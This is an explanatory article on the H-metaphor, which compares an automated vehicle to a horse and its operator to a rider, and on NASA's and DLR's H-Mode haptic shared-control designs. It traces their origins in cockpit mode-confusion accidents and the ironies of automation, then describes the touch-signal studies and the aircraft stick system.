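# The horse-and-rider metaphor and H-Mode: cooperative control between driver and automated vehicle

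## Why researchers wanted an alternative to on-off automation

The H-metaphor is a guideline for designing automated vehicles that compares the vehicle to a horse and the operator to a rider or cart driver. Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) proposed it in *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, a memorandum from NASA's Langley Research Center. Engineers later used it to build working controls for aircraft and cars under the name H-Mode.

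The memorandum started from problems in airliners. Cockpit automation had reduced pilots' physical work, but it had also led some crews to misread what the automation was doing or lose track of the flight. Much of this stemmed from an on-off division of labour. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes the traditional approach as binary, with each task assigned either to the human or to the machine. The alternatives then under discussion fell between these two options.

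### Cockpit automation in the 1980s and 1990s

Highly automated cockpits arrived in the early 1980s with the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, according to FlightGlobal. Their core was the flight management system, a computer that can fly a planned route with little further input. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) explains how pilots worked with it. The pilot types a sequence of targets into a keyboard unit, then presses a button that gives the computer control of the sideways path, the vertical path or both. If air traffic control changes the plan, the pilot can dial a single heading, height or speed into a second panel and select a simpler mode that captures and holds it. The pilot can also switch everything off and fly by hand. The automation had many modes, or settings that determine what it does with the pilot's inputs, including at least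 five methods for changing altitude.

Designers had also removed much of what a pilot could once feel. Flemisch and colleagues note that the stick in some aircraft had become a simple spring-loaded device. A pilot who moved it felt only the spring, and could not feel the other pilot's inputs or whether the aircraft's control surfaces were keeping up.

Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, found that the equipment in these aircraft worked as advertised and was highly reliable, though it replaced physical work with planning and monitoring. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), a review for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, concluded that automated aircraft generally had a better safety record than their predecessors. The case for an alternative therefore rests on particular kinds of failure in these aircraft.

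### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another, or does not know what the current mode will do next. In the simplest case, the same number means different things in different modes. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit in which pilots entered either a vertical speed or a descent angle through the same display, where the two values looked almost alike. The FAA team's list of accidents includes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992. The evidence suggests that the crew meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but selected a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

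A mode change that the pilot never asked for is a harder case. At Bangalore in February 1990, another A320 crashed after entering "open descent", a mode in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft holds its speed by pitching down. A pilot could select this mode directly, but it also came on if the pilot chose a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. According to Sarter and Woods, this indirect activation contributed to the crash. They infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was so close to the target and therefore had no reason to expect a mode change. The crew discovered the change 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

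Crashes are rare, so Sarter and Woods also studied ordinary flying. They sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. One crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000 without correcting the altitude in the computer. The aircraft then flew past the point where it should have started descending, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots worked out why. Because only about 15% of the pilots replied, those who had had trouble with the automation may well be over-represented.

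The same researchers' simulator study does not have that weakness, although it is small. Twenty airline pilots flew a scenario with many events designed to test their understanding of the automation. During an aborted take-off, 65% of them did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling engine thrust. Only four managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he had followed standard procedure without understanding what was happening.

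At Nagoya in April 1994, the crew and the autopilot of an Airbus A300-600 worked against each other. While flying the approach by hand, the crew accidentally pressed the switches for a go-around, the climb away from an abandoned landing. Engine power rose and the aircraft drifted above its path. The pilots pushed the nose down and then engaged the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode and so adjusted the tail to bring the nose up. By the time the crew attempted a real go-around, the aircraft was badly out of trim, and it stalled. The crash killed 264 people. H-Mode also has person and machine acting at the same time, which can prevent such conflicts only if each side's actions are apparent to the other.

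### Out of the loop, and the ironies of automation

A person is out of the loop when they no longer follow what the vehicle is doing closely enough to take over well. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of how this happens. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mostly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers who consider the operator unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they can't work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

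Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring an automated process may take over as a beginner and set the process swinging around its target value. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to step in within seconds doesn't have that time.

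She cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. They also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if it was installed because it decides faster and on more information than they do. The irony is that automation makes the job harder by removing the easy parts and leaving people with more difficult ones. Another irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the largest investment in training.

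Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and predates the cockpit evidence. Sarter and Woods's simulator findings only partly fit its argument, because their pilots' main problem was limited knowledge about modes, not manual skills that had faded from disuse. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) has since extended the argument to human-factors engineering itself, which tends to treat variability in human performance as a liability even though its own solutions depend on that variability.

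Bainbridge also noted that when a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, familiarity with the process does not help, and only a reliable automatic response will work. This limit applies to any scheme for keeping people involved.

Airlines coped with these problems by training professional pilots intensively and repeatedly. Flemisch and colleagues thought it unwise to give the same kind of automation to less trained users, such as car drivers.

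### Three layers of driving

Driving involves navigation, choosing manoeuvres and moment-to-moment control, each on a different timescale. A driver crossing a city to reach a railway station might choose the ring road over the centre. This is navigation, and the choice holds for many minutes. When a slow lorry appears ahead, the driver chooses a manoeuvre, either overtaking or staying behind, which plays out over several seconds. As long as the car is moving, the driver also controls it from moment to moment, making small corrections with the wheel and pedals to stay in the lane and keep a safe gap.

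The driver has to divide their attention among the three layers. Someone who tries to read a map in heavy traffic must still keep steering, an example Flemisch and colleagues use to show that manual control has its own drawbacks. The flight management system relieved pilots of the lowest layer almost completely. They programmed the route, the computer did the flying, and they lost the continuous sense of the aircraft that comes from handling it. The H-Mode researchers wanted to take most of the effort out of moment-to-moment control while keeping the person physically involved in it.

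### Sharing one control through touch

Haptic means working through touch. The 2003 memorandum defines it as a combination of the tactile sense (pressure and vibration on the skin) and the kinesthetic sense (the position and movement of one's limbs). An active control device is a steering wheel, stick or pedal with a motor in it, so that the automation can push back or signal through the control the person is using.

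In *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (2008), Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) give several reasons for using touch. Drivers feel a vibration in the steering wheel at the place where they have to react. A turning force can also show them which way to steer, which a warning tone cannot easily do. Drivers can signal back through the wheel too, by pushing through the resistance to show that they intend to leave the lane.

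In shared control, person and automation act on the same control task at the same time, often through one such device. The mechanics are simple. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, model a steering wheel with a motor on its shaft roughly as follows:

inertia × angular acceleration + damping × angular velocity = driver's torque + motor's torque + torque from the vehicle

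Torque is turning force, and the terms on the right add up, so the driver's and motor's inputs both count, without a switch to select between them. If the driver and motor turn the wheel in the same direction, each needs to supply less torque. If they turn it in opposite directions, the stronger one prevails and the driver feels the difference.

DLR's researchers pointed to an early example already on the road in 2008, a lane-keeping assistant that supplied about 80% of the force needed to keep the car on the road and left the driver to supply the other 20%. If a bend calls for 5 newton-metres of torque at the wheel, the motor provides 4 and the driver must provide 1, so a driver who lets go will leave the lane. Flemisch and colleagues say this keeps the driver in the loop, but they offer no measurements for that production system. A steady pull on the wheel shows only that the driver is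 holding it, and an experiment is needed to find out whether the driver is also following the traffic.

The arrangement has an obvious weakness during lane changes, when the motor keeps pulling towards the centre of the old lane while the driver steers for the new one. Nishimura and colleagues detect this by multiplying each side's torque by the car's sideways speed and averaging the result over a short period. A positive figure means that the torque acts in the direction the car is moving. If the driver's figure is positive and the motor's is clearly negative, the driver is steering against the motor. Any shared system therefore needs a way to resolve conflicting inputs into one action, which engineers call arbitration. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) note in *Haptic shared control* that design guidelines commonly agree that the human should interact continuously with the automation and keep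 final authority.

### What a design metaphor does

Drivers cannot tell from a motor in the steering wheel alone what sort of machine they are using or what to expect of it. Flemisch and colleagues approached this problem through design researcher Donald Norman's distinction between the designer's model of how a system works and the model a user forms by using it. The designer and user normally never meet, so the designer can communicate only through what Norman calls the system image, which is the physical product together with its labels, displays and manuals. If the system image is unclear or inconsistent, the user forms the wrong model.

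Some pilots in Sarter and Woods' cockpit studies entered a new target for the flight path but did not activate a mode to pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. They had treated the computer like a human crew member, who would only have needed to hear the new target. The pilots had come up with this mistaken comparison themselves.

A design metaphor deliberately gives people a better comparison, using something they already know to explain something they don't. The standard example is the computer desktop, which Xerox introduced and Apple and others refined. People who have handled paper documents on a desk can guess how to handle electronic ones on a screen, and they correct their guesses through use. Designers always keep only some features of the source, and Flemisch and colleagues warn that a metaphor can be stretched only so far before it stops helping. They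 chose the horse as the source for a vehicle that can steer itself but still responds to the person in charge.

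## The 2003 NASA proposal: a vehicle that behaves like a horse

Six researchers wrote the H-metaphor memorandum. Frank Flemisch of the University of Munich had come to NASA's Langley Research Center on a research associateship, and Catherine Adams, Sheila Conway, Kenneth Goodrich, Michael Palmer and Paul Schutte worked there. NASA published the paper as a technical memorandum, a category for preliminary work without extensive analysis. It has about thirty pages, many of them on horses and riding, and contains no experiment.

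### The cyclist and the mounted policeman

Flemisch and colleagues introduce the idea with a story. A cyclist is hurrying to an appointment through a wooded park full of people. The cyclist doesn't know the park well and can't read a map while steering around trees and walkers, so has to keep stopping. The cyclist notices a policeman moving quickly through the same crowd. The policeman keeps turning his attention to the people around him, yet has no trouble avoiding obstacles. When he reaches a clearing, the cyclist sees that the policeman is riding a horse.

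A horse avoids trees and people by instinct, so its rider can look at a map. The saddle and reins also let the rider feel what the horse is doing. If the horse is unsure where to go, it may slow down, look for a clear path and try to regain the rider's attention. It reacts to sudden danger by itself, and the rider can take up the reins at any time to command it more directly.

The memorandum then describes the same scene with a car or aircraft that senses and avoids obstacles and has an active joystick instead of reins. The operator could navigate, talk to someone or enjoy the scenery while feeling through the joystick what the vehicle was doing. The vehicle would become more cautious in danger or uncertainty, and the operator would feel which way it was heading. A tighter grip on the joystick would give the operator more direct control.

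The horse helps the policeman in two ways. It avoids obstacles, so he can look elsewhere, as could the driver of any sufficiently capable self-driving vehicle. His physical contact with the horse also keeps him aware of what it is doing, which distinguishes the H-metaphor from ordinary automation. The story illustrates that second benefit but is not evidence that a joystick would provide it. The policeman is also a practised rider on a trained horse, and a beginner on a nervous horse might well have got through the park more slowly than the cyclist.

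### How people communicate with horses

Riders signal to a horse with their hands, legs, seat and weight, along with a few words. Some of these signals are discrete. Each change of gait, between walk, trot, canter and gallop, has its own cue. A light squeeze with both calves starts a walk, and a quick double squeeze turns the walk into a trot. To stop, the rider pulls and releases the reins, shifts backwards and down into the saddle, squeezes with the calves, and may also say "Whoa".

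Other signals are continuous. In a closely controlled left turn, the rider squeezes the left rein and keeps the left calf pressed against the horse, which stops its shoulder and midsection from falling into the turn. Lighter touches from the right calf keep it moving forward and stop its hindquarters from drifting outwards. Flemisch and colleagues compare this to a pilot using stick and rudder together to keep an aircraft's tail from skidding. Advanced riders rely more on subtle shifts of weight, which are harder to learn.

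The horse replies mainly through movements that the rider feels, but also through signals that the rider can see or hear. One ear forward and one back means the horse is listening to the rider, and a snort is a warning.

A cart driver has no bodily contact with the horse and works mainly through the reins, along with a whip, voice commands and sometimes a brake. The memorandum quotes the German National Equestrian Federation, which teaches drivers to always keep a "soft, steady, elastic connection" between their hand and the horse's mouth. In its system, drivers turn by yielding the outside rein, so to go left, the driver twists the hand to give a little of the right rein. Most people who use carts for everyday work just pull left or right, and learn from informal instruction and trial and error.

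*Application of the H-Mode*, a later paper by Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues, explains how the reins carry messages in both directions. When a cart horse starts to turn its head to avoid a rut, the driver feels the tension in the reins change. The driver can accept the new direction by relaxing the tension or reject it by increasing the tension. Neither of them needs a word for "rut" or "left", because the pull has a direction. If the horse feels no tension, it can infer that the driver is not very involved and adjust its expectations of them.

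Cart driving is also easier than riding to imitate with a machine. A motorised stick acts on the hand much as reins do, whereas a vehicle that responded to a rider's legs and seat would need far more equipment. Flemisch and colleagues suggested starting with an active side-stick and adding other channels later. They also saw no need to copy everything about riding, because horses were not designed to carry people and some of the cues are more obscure than they would need to be in an engineered vehicle.

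### Tight rein and loose rein

In tight rein, the person leads and controls the movement directly, as a rider does in dressage. Goodrich and colleagues describe the horse as still handling the lowest-level control and watching for hazards while the rider decides what happens.

In loose rein, the horse does most of the controlling while the rider concentrates on something else. Flemisch and colleagues give the examples of Native Americans shooting buffalo from horseback and cowboys roping cattle. The rider stays in physical contact with the horse, can make fine adjustments and can return to tight rein when necessary. A cowboy chasing a calf leaves the running to the horse but can still influence how it is positioned relative to the calf and whether it goes left or right of a hazard or jumps over it. Conventional automation made such small interventions difficult because, as Goodrich and colleagues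 put it, control tended to be "all or nothing".

The 2003 memorandum left open whether tight and loose rein should be separate modes or the two ends of a continuum. Engineers might build them into the vehicle as explicit settings, or the two might emerge from how people used the vehicle. The NASA team also had not settled what should happen between them. Person and machine might contribute equally, or the design might have a "teeter-totter" (see-saw) characteristic that would make an equal share difficult or impossible. The team suggested that a firm grip could shift the lead from the vehicle to the person, and that other transitions might combine a discrete signal with a change in force.

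Separate modes are easier to explain and display than a continuum, but they bring back the possibility of mode confusion. A continuum avoids sudden switches, though it may leave the person unsure how much of the work the vehicle is doing. The see-saw would reduce that uncertainty by making one side clearly dominant, but shifting control between the two sides would be more like a switch.

### What the vehicle must do on its own

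A horse-like vehicle must be able to travel safely without constant instructions. According to Flemisch and colleagues, it must combine information about its surroundings, its own condition and the operator's intentions, then choose a path. The path should follow the operator's wishes unless there is good cause to deviate. The memorandum gives no rule for what counts as good cause, so the engineers who built H-Mode had to work that out themselves.

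When nobody is directing it, the vehicle should seek safety by stopping or avoiding danger. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to do something else, so Goodrich and colleagues propose that it declare an emergency and divert to a suitable airport if the pilot becomes incapacitated.

The vehicle must be able to sense how engaged the person is. An autopilot that needs no physical input has little evidence of this. Goodrich and colleagues cite the loss of the Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart as a case in which the crew's incapacitation went undetected until the situation was extreme. Continuous contact through a stick would provide some evidence of engagement, although a relaxed person and an inattentive one may hold it in much the same way.

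The vehicle must also make its intended action felt, which the memorandum calls "transparency of will". If the vehicle departs from the operator's instructions, the operator should understand at once how serious the situation is and what the vehicle is about to do. Its behaviour has to be predictable enough that people can safely look away, even in unusual situations and at the limits of its performance. Automation at the time was often ineffective or even dangerous in those conditions, which are also when the operator is busiest.

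Flemisch and colleagues did not think a horse-like vehicle needed human-like intelligence. A horse can see almost all the way around itself, but when running it cannot see obstacles directly in front of its feet and relies partly on what it saw several strides earlier. In maze and pattern-recognition tests, horses showed only a modest ability to learn associations, though they remembered them well months later. People still trust horses with their lives on dangerous ground. The NASA team concluded that engineers should focus on the limited set of situations that matter for a vehicle's immediate safety and intended use.

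Goodrich and colleagues proposed that the person back up the automation in situations that require general intelligence, while the automation attends to routine hazards without getting tired. Their example was an object on the road that could be an empty bag or a chunk of concrete, which machines of the time could not reliably tell apart.

They also restricted the metaphor to near-term actions, because horses do not worry about what lies hours ahead. In a car, the metaphor would cover manoeuvres and moment-to-moment control, and a separate system would help plan the route. The restriction applies even where technology would allow the operator to program a long sequence of actions. It keeps the operator regularly involved and the vocabulary of signals small enough for person and vehicle to communicate quickly in an emergency. It also takes away a convenience that pilots already had, so it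 is worthwhile only if regular involvement keeps people aware.

### Comparison with cars and airliners

The memorandum includes a table that compares a conventional vehicle, such as a car without cruise control, with a late 20th-century airliner and a horse or horse-like vehicle. In slightly simplified wording, it reads:

| Characteristic | Conventional vehicle | Conventionally automated vehicle | Horse or horse-like vehicle |
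|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of communication | Mainly one-way | Mainly one-way, some two-way | Mainly two-way |
| Coding | Analogue and spatial | Mostly verbal or abstract, some spatial | Mostly analogue and spatial, some verbal or abstract |
| Senses used | Several, including touch | Mainly vision, some others | Several, with a strong role for touch |
| Discrete or continuous | Mostly continuous input | More discrete input and output | A mix of both |
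| Importance of vision for guidance | High | High | Medium |
| Redundancy | Low | Medium | High |
| Negotiation of different wills | None | Hidden and brittle, either/or | Open and fluid |
| Who is in the physical loop | The human, apart from low-level functions | Either human or automation on each axis | Human and automation together |

The first row concerns who can send messages to whom. The driver of a conventional car gives commands through the wheel and pedals, and the car carries them out. A horse also signals its intentions to the rider, as in the example of the rut.

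Coding is the form these messages take. Turning a wheel further to the left produces a sharper left turn, so the input resembles its result. A pilot who types the name of a waypoint into the flight management computer is using an abstract code, and a small error can select a completely different place. Goodrich and colleagues connect this kind of input to the crash of American Airlines flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, whose crew mistakenly entered a waypoint unrelated to their intended route. A pilot can also make a mistake with a stick, but sees and feels the result straight away.

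The row on different wills covers cases where the person and the machine are trying to do different things. A car without automation has no aims of its own, so this conflict can't arise. In an airliner, the crew often can't see what the automation is trying to do, and one side normally has to switch off or overpower the other. Such a conflict can end in a crash, as it did at Nagoya, where the crew and autopilot worked against each other. With a horse-like vehicle, the person would feel the disagreement in their hand as it began and could give way or insist.

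The physical loop is the cycle of sensing and moving by which someone controls a vehicle. In an airliner, either the pilot or the automation was in this loop on each axis, or separate direction of control. A horse and rider are in it together. This row contrasts most directly with the on-off division of labour in the cockpit, and most of the other rows depend on it. Two-way communication through the reins, for example, is possible only while both horse and rider are in the loop.

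Redundancy means that the same message is sent in more than one way, as when a rider asks for a halt with reins, weight and voice. The entry for vision may be the most ambitious in the table. If touch can lower the importance of vision from high to medium, the driver could spend more time looking at a map. But touch lets the driver feel what the vehicle is doing, and reveals much less about what the vehicle has failed to detect.

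The last column covers both real horses and vehicles that nobody had yet built, so its entries describe the animals and set goals for the machines. Flemisch and colleagues acknowledged that such a list could offer only general hints. They wanted people to grasp how to deal with the vehicle as a whole, a quality they called its "interaction Gestalt". They recommended that readers ride a motorcycle, drive a car with cruise control and then ride a horse to feel the difference.

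### Training, bonding and herds

Horses need training before people can ride them safely. Trainers apply pressure with a hand, leg or rein and release it as soon as the horse responds correctly. They also gradually expose the horse to strange things, such as a flapping sack, until it learns to ignore them. Consistent handling makes the horse more relaxed, while inconsistent handling makes it rigid and may lead it to ignore the rider altogether. Horses also judge where a rider stands in their social hierarchy, which affects whose lead they follow in danger.

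Flemisch and colleagues used the training of a young horse mainly as a guideline for developing and testing a vehicle in stages. They advised engineers to begin with direct physical interaction and add longer-term learning later. Eventually, a vehicle might adapt to its operator over time, whereas with existing vehicles only the operator adapts.

This ambition could conflict with two others in the same memorandum, predictability and a common haptic "language" for cars and aircraft. A vehicle that keeps adapting may become harder to predict. The NASA team also hoped that a person could move between cars and aircraft without relearning the language, but vehicles that had each adapted to a different owner could come to differ in how they used it.

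The memorandum extends the comparison to groups. Horses tend to follow one another, and vehicles that could do the same could travel in close formation on a motorway or keep their spacing on the approach to a busy airport. Each vehicle would handle its own merging and distances, so a complex traffic flow could arise from fairly simple local behaviour. Such systems can also behave in unforeseen ways. The memorandum states, "We do not want a destructive stampede," and therefore insists that operators keep appropriate authority.

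### Caveats and forerunners

The NASA proposal acknowledged the weaknesses of horses. Even routine riding requires vigilance, and riding well takes substantial training. The proposal cited the Greek myth in which Bellerophon tried to fly too high on the winged horse Pegasus and fell to the ground. The need for training is a problem for the proposal's argument, because it had objected to giving airline-style automation to people with little training. It replied that designers should aim for ease of use and high reliability, but that any technology would still require some training and vigilance.

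They also considered it premature to expect a machine as capable as a horse. They chose the horse because people in almost any culture can understand it as a means of transport with an intelligence of its own. Their model was a good, well-trained horse that supports its rider, and they were not proposing a replica of a horse or a vehicle with the temperament of some horses. They intended the vehicle to operate without a person only in abnormal conditions, such as when the operator is incapacitated.

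A vehicle below a certain level of intelligence and reliability might "go lame" or "buck", which could make it worse than no such vehicle at all. Flemisch and colleagues thought that existing technology was good enough for first versions in well-structured settings, but that more complex settings would need better sensing, software that engineers could verify, and ways to infer what the operator intended. They expected several rounds of development, with human-factors specialists involved from the start. Flemisch, Goodrich and Conway (2005), in *At the crossroads of manually controlled and automated transport*, reported preliminary results from a simple H-Mode.

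Some engineers were likely to find the equestrian material too vague. It included "feelage", a riding teacher's word for a remembered bodily feeling that guides the rider's next action. The proposal conceded that such ideas might lie outside accepted scientific methods. For readers who preferred harder technology, it offered "haptic" as a second meaning of the H and a first step towards the horse metaphor.

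The 2003 proposal does not claim to be the first to draw on horses. Connell and Viola had used the horse in 1990 to motivate the internal structure of a mobile robot, whereas the 2003 proposal gives much more attention to the interaction between the machine and the person. Zelenka and colleagues had built a guidance system for a semi-autonomous helicopter, which they described in a 1996 paper on NASA's programme for automated flight close to the ground. The memorandum links the helicopter to the horse idea only through "informal sources", so that influence is uncertain.

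### Donald Norman and the horse

Norman (2007) brought the comparison to a wider audience in *The Design of Future Things*, a book about smart cars and household devices. The NASA team had already drawn on his work on mental models. Quinn (2013), in *Norman's Design of Future Things*, reports that Norman uses the horse and rider to illustrate the relationship between a person and a partly aware machine, and that he discusses loose-rein and close-rein control, the latter corresponding to tight rein. In the reading list for his conference talk *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman (2014) includes the 2003 memorandum and notes that his book also discusses it.

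Norman had his own reason for comparing machines to animals. Experientia's *Donald Norman on the design of future things* quotes from the first chapter, in which he argues that people and machines do not really converse, because people issue instructions and machines emit signals, producing "two monologues". Real dialogue requires common ground, meaning shared knowledge and experience, which he thought a human and a machine could not have. He therefore suggested treating machines somewhat as people treat animals, which are intelligent but understand a situation differently. Sometimes the person should obey the machine, and sometimes the reverse. His reasoning adds to the NASA argument, which had recommended the horse largely because people would find it familiar.

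Norman called his alternative "natural interaction". Quinn lists six principles from the book, including predictable behaviour, rich and natural signals, and continual awareness without annoyance. A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*The Design of Future Things*, 2008) warned that analytically minded readers might see little more than a brand name and a set of bland principles. The criticism has some force, since hardly anyone would dispute that a car should be predictable. The H-metaphor gives designers more specific guidance, which is to maintain a continuous force between hand and machine and let the person tighten or loosen control through it.

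Norman and the NASA team also differed on full automation. In the abstract of a July 2007 lecture, also titled *The Design of Future Things*, Norman (2007) called full automation probably inevitable and expected it to bring significant safety benefits. He considered partial automation confusing and dangerous, and there he wanted technology to augment people's abilities. By 2014 he was recommending that, until full automation arrived, drivers should give high-level guidance about where to turn and how fast to go, while the car did the precise steering and braking. The NASA team was less committed to full automation as the end point. Goodrich and colleagues thought the H-metaphor might be a necessary step towards vehicles that routinely operate in complex, safety-critical settings without human backup, but in many cases an alternative to them.

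Quinn remarks that a rider can sometimes be asleep, and remembers a man in an Irish pub who missed the days when the horse knew the way home. Loose rein, as the 2003 memorandum defines it, does not cover a sleeping rider, who can't make adjustments or take up the reins. If the operator were unresponsive, a horse-like vehicle would be expected to bring itself to a safe state.

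## First touch signals and the aircraft version, 2004 to 2012

The 2003 memorandum described at length how riders and horses communicate, but made only a few suggestions about the signals that a motorised stick should use. NASA began to work out these signals in an exploratory study, which DLR later extended in Germany. Flemisch and colleagues presented preliminary results in Hanover in June 2005. *Application of the H-Mode, a Design and Interaction Concept*, by Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues, explains the method. NASA then developed the signals into a control system for aircraft and tested it with pilots in simulators.

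### The distance-keeping study and the theatre system

The researchers began with a simulated vehicle that could start, stop and change speed but could not turn. Participants controlled it with an active side-stick, a small motorised joystick. They started and stopped the vehicle, kept a set distance behind another one, and switched between tight rein and loose rein. While keeping their distance and switching, they also did a second task to divide their attention.

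On the display, triangular zones marked growing risk as the vehicle strayed from the right distance, and rectangular zones marked serious danger. The participant and the automation could have different zones. In a situation called "ice", for instance, their goals differed and they had to find a compromise through the forces on the stick, like the horse and driver who disagree about a rut. The task involved only one axis, so it could show whether a person and a machine can negotiate by touch over "closer" and "further away", but not over left and right.

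For much of the study, a member of the team played the automation, sitting behind a curtain with a second side-stick electronically linked to the participant's. The researchers called this set-up a theatre system. They left the curtain open during training and closed it for the assessments.

The theatre system is a variant of the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which an experimenter secretly plays the part of a machine. *The theater-system technique* (Schieben, Heesen and colleagues, 2009) traces the Wizard of Oz technique to research that emulated automatic speech recognition. Participants in the original version do not know about the experimenter, whereas those in the NASA study knew from the beginning.

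The theatre let designers try out a push or a vibration before anyone had written software for it. But a human partner can sense hesitation and adapt to it in ways that a program may not, so a signal that works well between two people could fail between a person and a machine. The NASA team also programmed some of the signals into simple prototypes and had participants try them, which partly addresses this problem.

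A small design team first worked out a set of signals in the theatre and refined them with other colleagues. The researchers then asked outside participants what they would expect the vehicle to do in each situation, and let them try it without training. They taught the signals only after that, and compared them with what the participants had expected. Finally, they adjusted the design to fit those expectations better.

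### The touch vocabulary

The study produced a first draft of a language for the stick:

| Signal | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Vibration | How much danger there is and how much of the control the automation has |
| Push on the stick | Move away from the danger |
| Double tick | Request for a step change in distance or speed |
| Firm grip, with a "no" signal if necessary | The person takes over, from loose rein to tight rein |
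| Relaxed hand, a "yes" signal, or both | The person hands over, from tight rein to loose rein |

To hand over control, the person first led the vehicle into the manoeuvre they wanted it to continue. For example, a driver who wanted to follow the vehicle ahead at a certain distance set that distance and then relaxed their hand. In loose rein, the driver could still fine-tune the distance without taking over. The language also included arbitration rules, which determined whether the person or the vehicle had priority when their inputs conflicted.

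Handing over control by relaxing the hand is close to what a rider does, but people also relax their hands when they are distracted or falling asleep. A separate "yes" signal is harder to give by accident. NASA's later aircraft designs relied mainly on this signal, which the pilot gave with a trigger on the stick.

Vibration is the least self-explanatory signal in the table, because it has no direction and carries two messages at once. Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues at Delft University of Technology later tested a different vibration cue, which warned pilots that they were near the limits of safe flight. They report that it brought no improvement the first time a pilot met an emergency, although it might help in training. They then designed feedback that would guide the pilot instead. The result comes from another system, but it suggests that people have to learn what a vibration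 means, whereas a push already shows them what to do.

According to Goodrich and colleagues, the signals matched most of what the participants expected, and the prototypes were "quite intuitive" for their stage of development. The group was small, and the team was still adjusting the design to people's expectations. The study therefore supports the vocabulary as a reasonable starting point, but it was not designed to test whether the vocabulary makes anyone safer.

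### How the aircraft system worked

NASA extended its simulation from one dimension to two, and then to a light aircraft near a typical small airport. *The Naturalistic Flight Deck System* (Schutte, Goodrich and colleagues, 2007) included H-Mode in a design for a whole single-pilot cockpit. A separate planning device handled the route, and H-Mode handled everything that moved the aircraft.

The computer first assesses the situation by combining sensor readings with stored maps of terrain and airspace. It picks out dangers, lesser conflicts and things worth flying towards, such as a runway. It then chooses a course of action, giving priority to its own safety, then to what the pilot is currently asking for, then to regulations, and last to the planned route. The 2003 memorandum had left open when a vehicle may depart from its operator's wishes, and this ranking is NASA's answer. To avoid obstacles,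 the prototypes used potential-field guidance, which treats each obstacle as a source of repulsion that grows stronger as the aircraft gets closer.

The computer carries out its choice by moving the pilot's stick. Every stick has a zero-force position, where it rests if nobody touches it. When the automation wants to turn left, it shifts this position to the left, and a pilot who is lightly holding the stick feels it move. A pilot who disagrees can push it back. Leaving aside the small force it takes to move the stick at all, the result is roughly:

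stick position = zero-force position + (pilot's force ÷ stiffness of the stick)

Suppose, for illustration, that the automation moves the stick's zero-force position 4 degrees to the left, and the stick has a stiffness of 5 newtons per degree. The pilot must then push right with 20 newtons to bring the stick back to the centre and fly straight on. If the computer doubles the stiffness, the pilot must push with 40 newtons. The system can thus resist the pilot's input weakly or strongly while leaving the pilot able to overrule it.

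The position of the stick then goes to the inner control loop, which operates the engine and wing controls to produce the requested movement. The loop treats the stick position as a requested direction of flight, so the pilot doesn't have to manage the aircraft's attitude from second to second. It also keeps the aircraft from stalling or exceeding its other limits. Goodrich and colleagues compare this loop to a horse's spinal cord and muscles.

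In the 2011 version, the stick and throttle were the only connection between the higher-level automation and the inner loop. The pilot and the automation therefore could not work against each other through separate controls, as they had at Nagoya.

The interaction manager sits between the pilot and the rest of the automation. It measures the force of the pilot's hand, interprets it according to the situation, and handles the change between tight and loose rein. It also changes how the stick feels, for example by making it heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit. It conveys simple messages with a handful of signals that mean "yes", "no", an emphatic "NO", "I am unsure" and "I want your attention".

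In tight rein, NASA's aircraft version did little until it detected a conflict. It then alerted the pilot and, if the danger passed a set threshold, pushed the stick towards safety. DLR was meanwhile exploring a car version that would gently suggest a path even in tight rein. NASA's approach gives the pilot fewer forces to interpret, but also less practice at interpreting them before an emergency.

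Schutte and colleagues envisaged three levels of response. If the pilot's command is safe and permitted, the stick doesn't resist. If it is safe but breaks a rule, the pilot feels mild resistance and gets a spoken or visual objection. If it is unsafe, the resistance is heavy and the system gives a warning. For example, a pilot who starts to taxi without clearance has to keep pressing against mild resistance. When the pilot lets go, the aircraft stops, unless it is crossing an active runway, in which case it continues to the far side first.

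This scheme could fail if the computer's assessment of the danger is wrong, since it would then push against a pilot who is right. Goodrich and colleagues therefore suggested that the automation should reduce or end its opposition once a pilot has clearly shown an informed intention to continue. They did not specify how software would recognise that an intention was informed, and a confused pilot may push just as firmly as one who has seen something the sensors did not detect.

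### Joining a holding pattern and confirming a landing

A holding pattern is a circuit that an aircraft flies while waiting, usually at a fixed point near an airport. In the aircraft H-Mode, the pilot joined one as follows:

1. The display shows the fixed point as a transparent pole. The pilot, in tight rein, steers until the symbol for the aircraft's flight path rests on it.
2. The height at which the symbol touches the pole selects the altitude, which the computer rounds to the nearest suitable value.
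3. The computer highlights the holding pattern to show that it can fly it.
4. The pilot gives a "yes" signal. A magenta line shows the path that the automation will follow, and the stick changes its feel to indicate loose rein.

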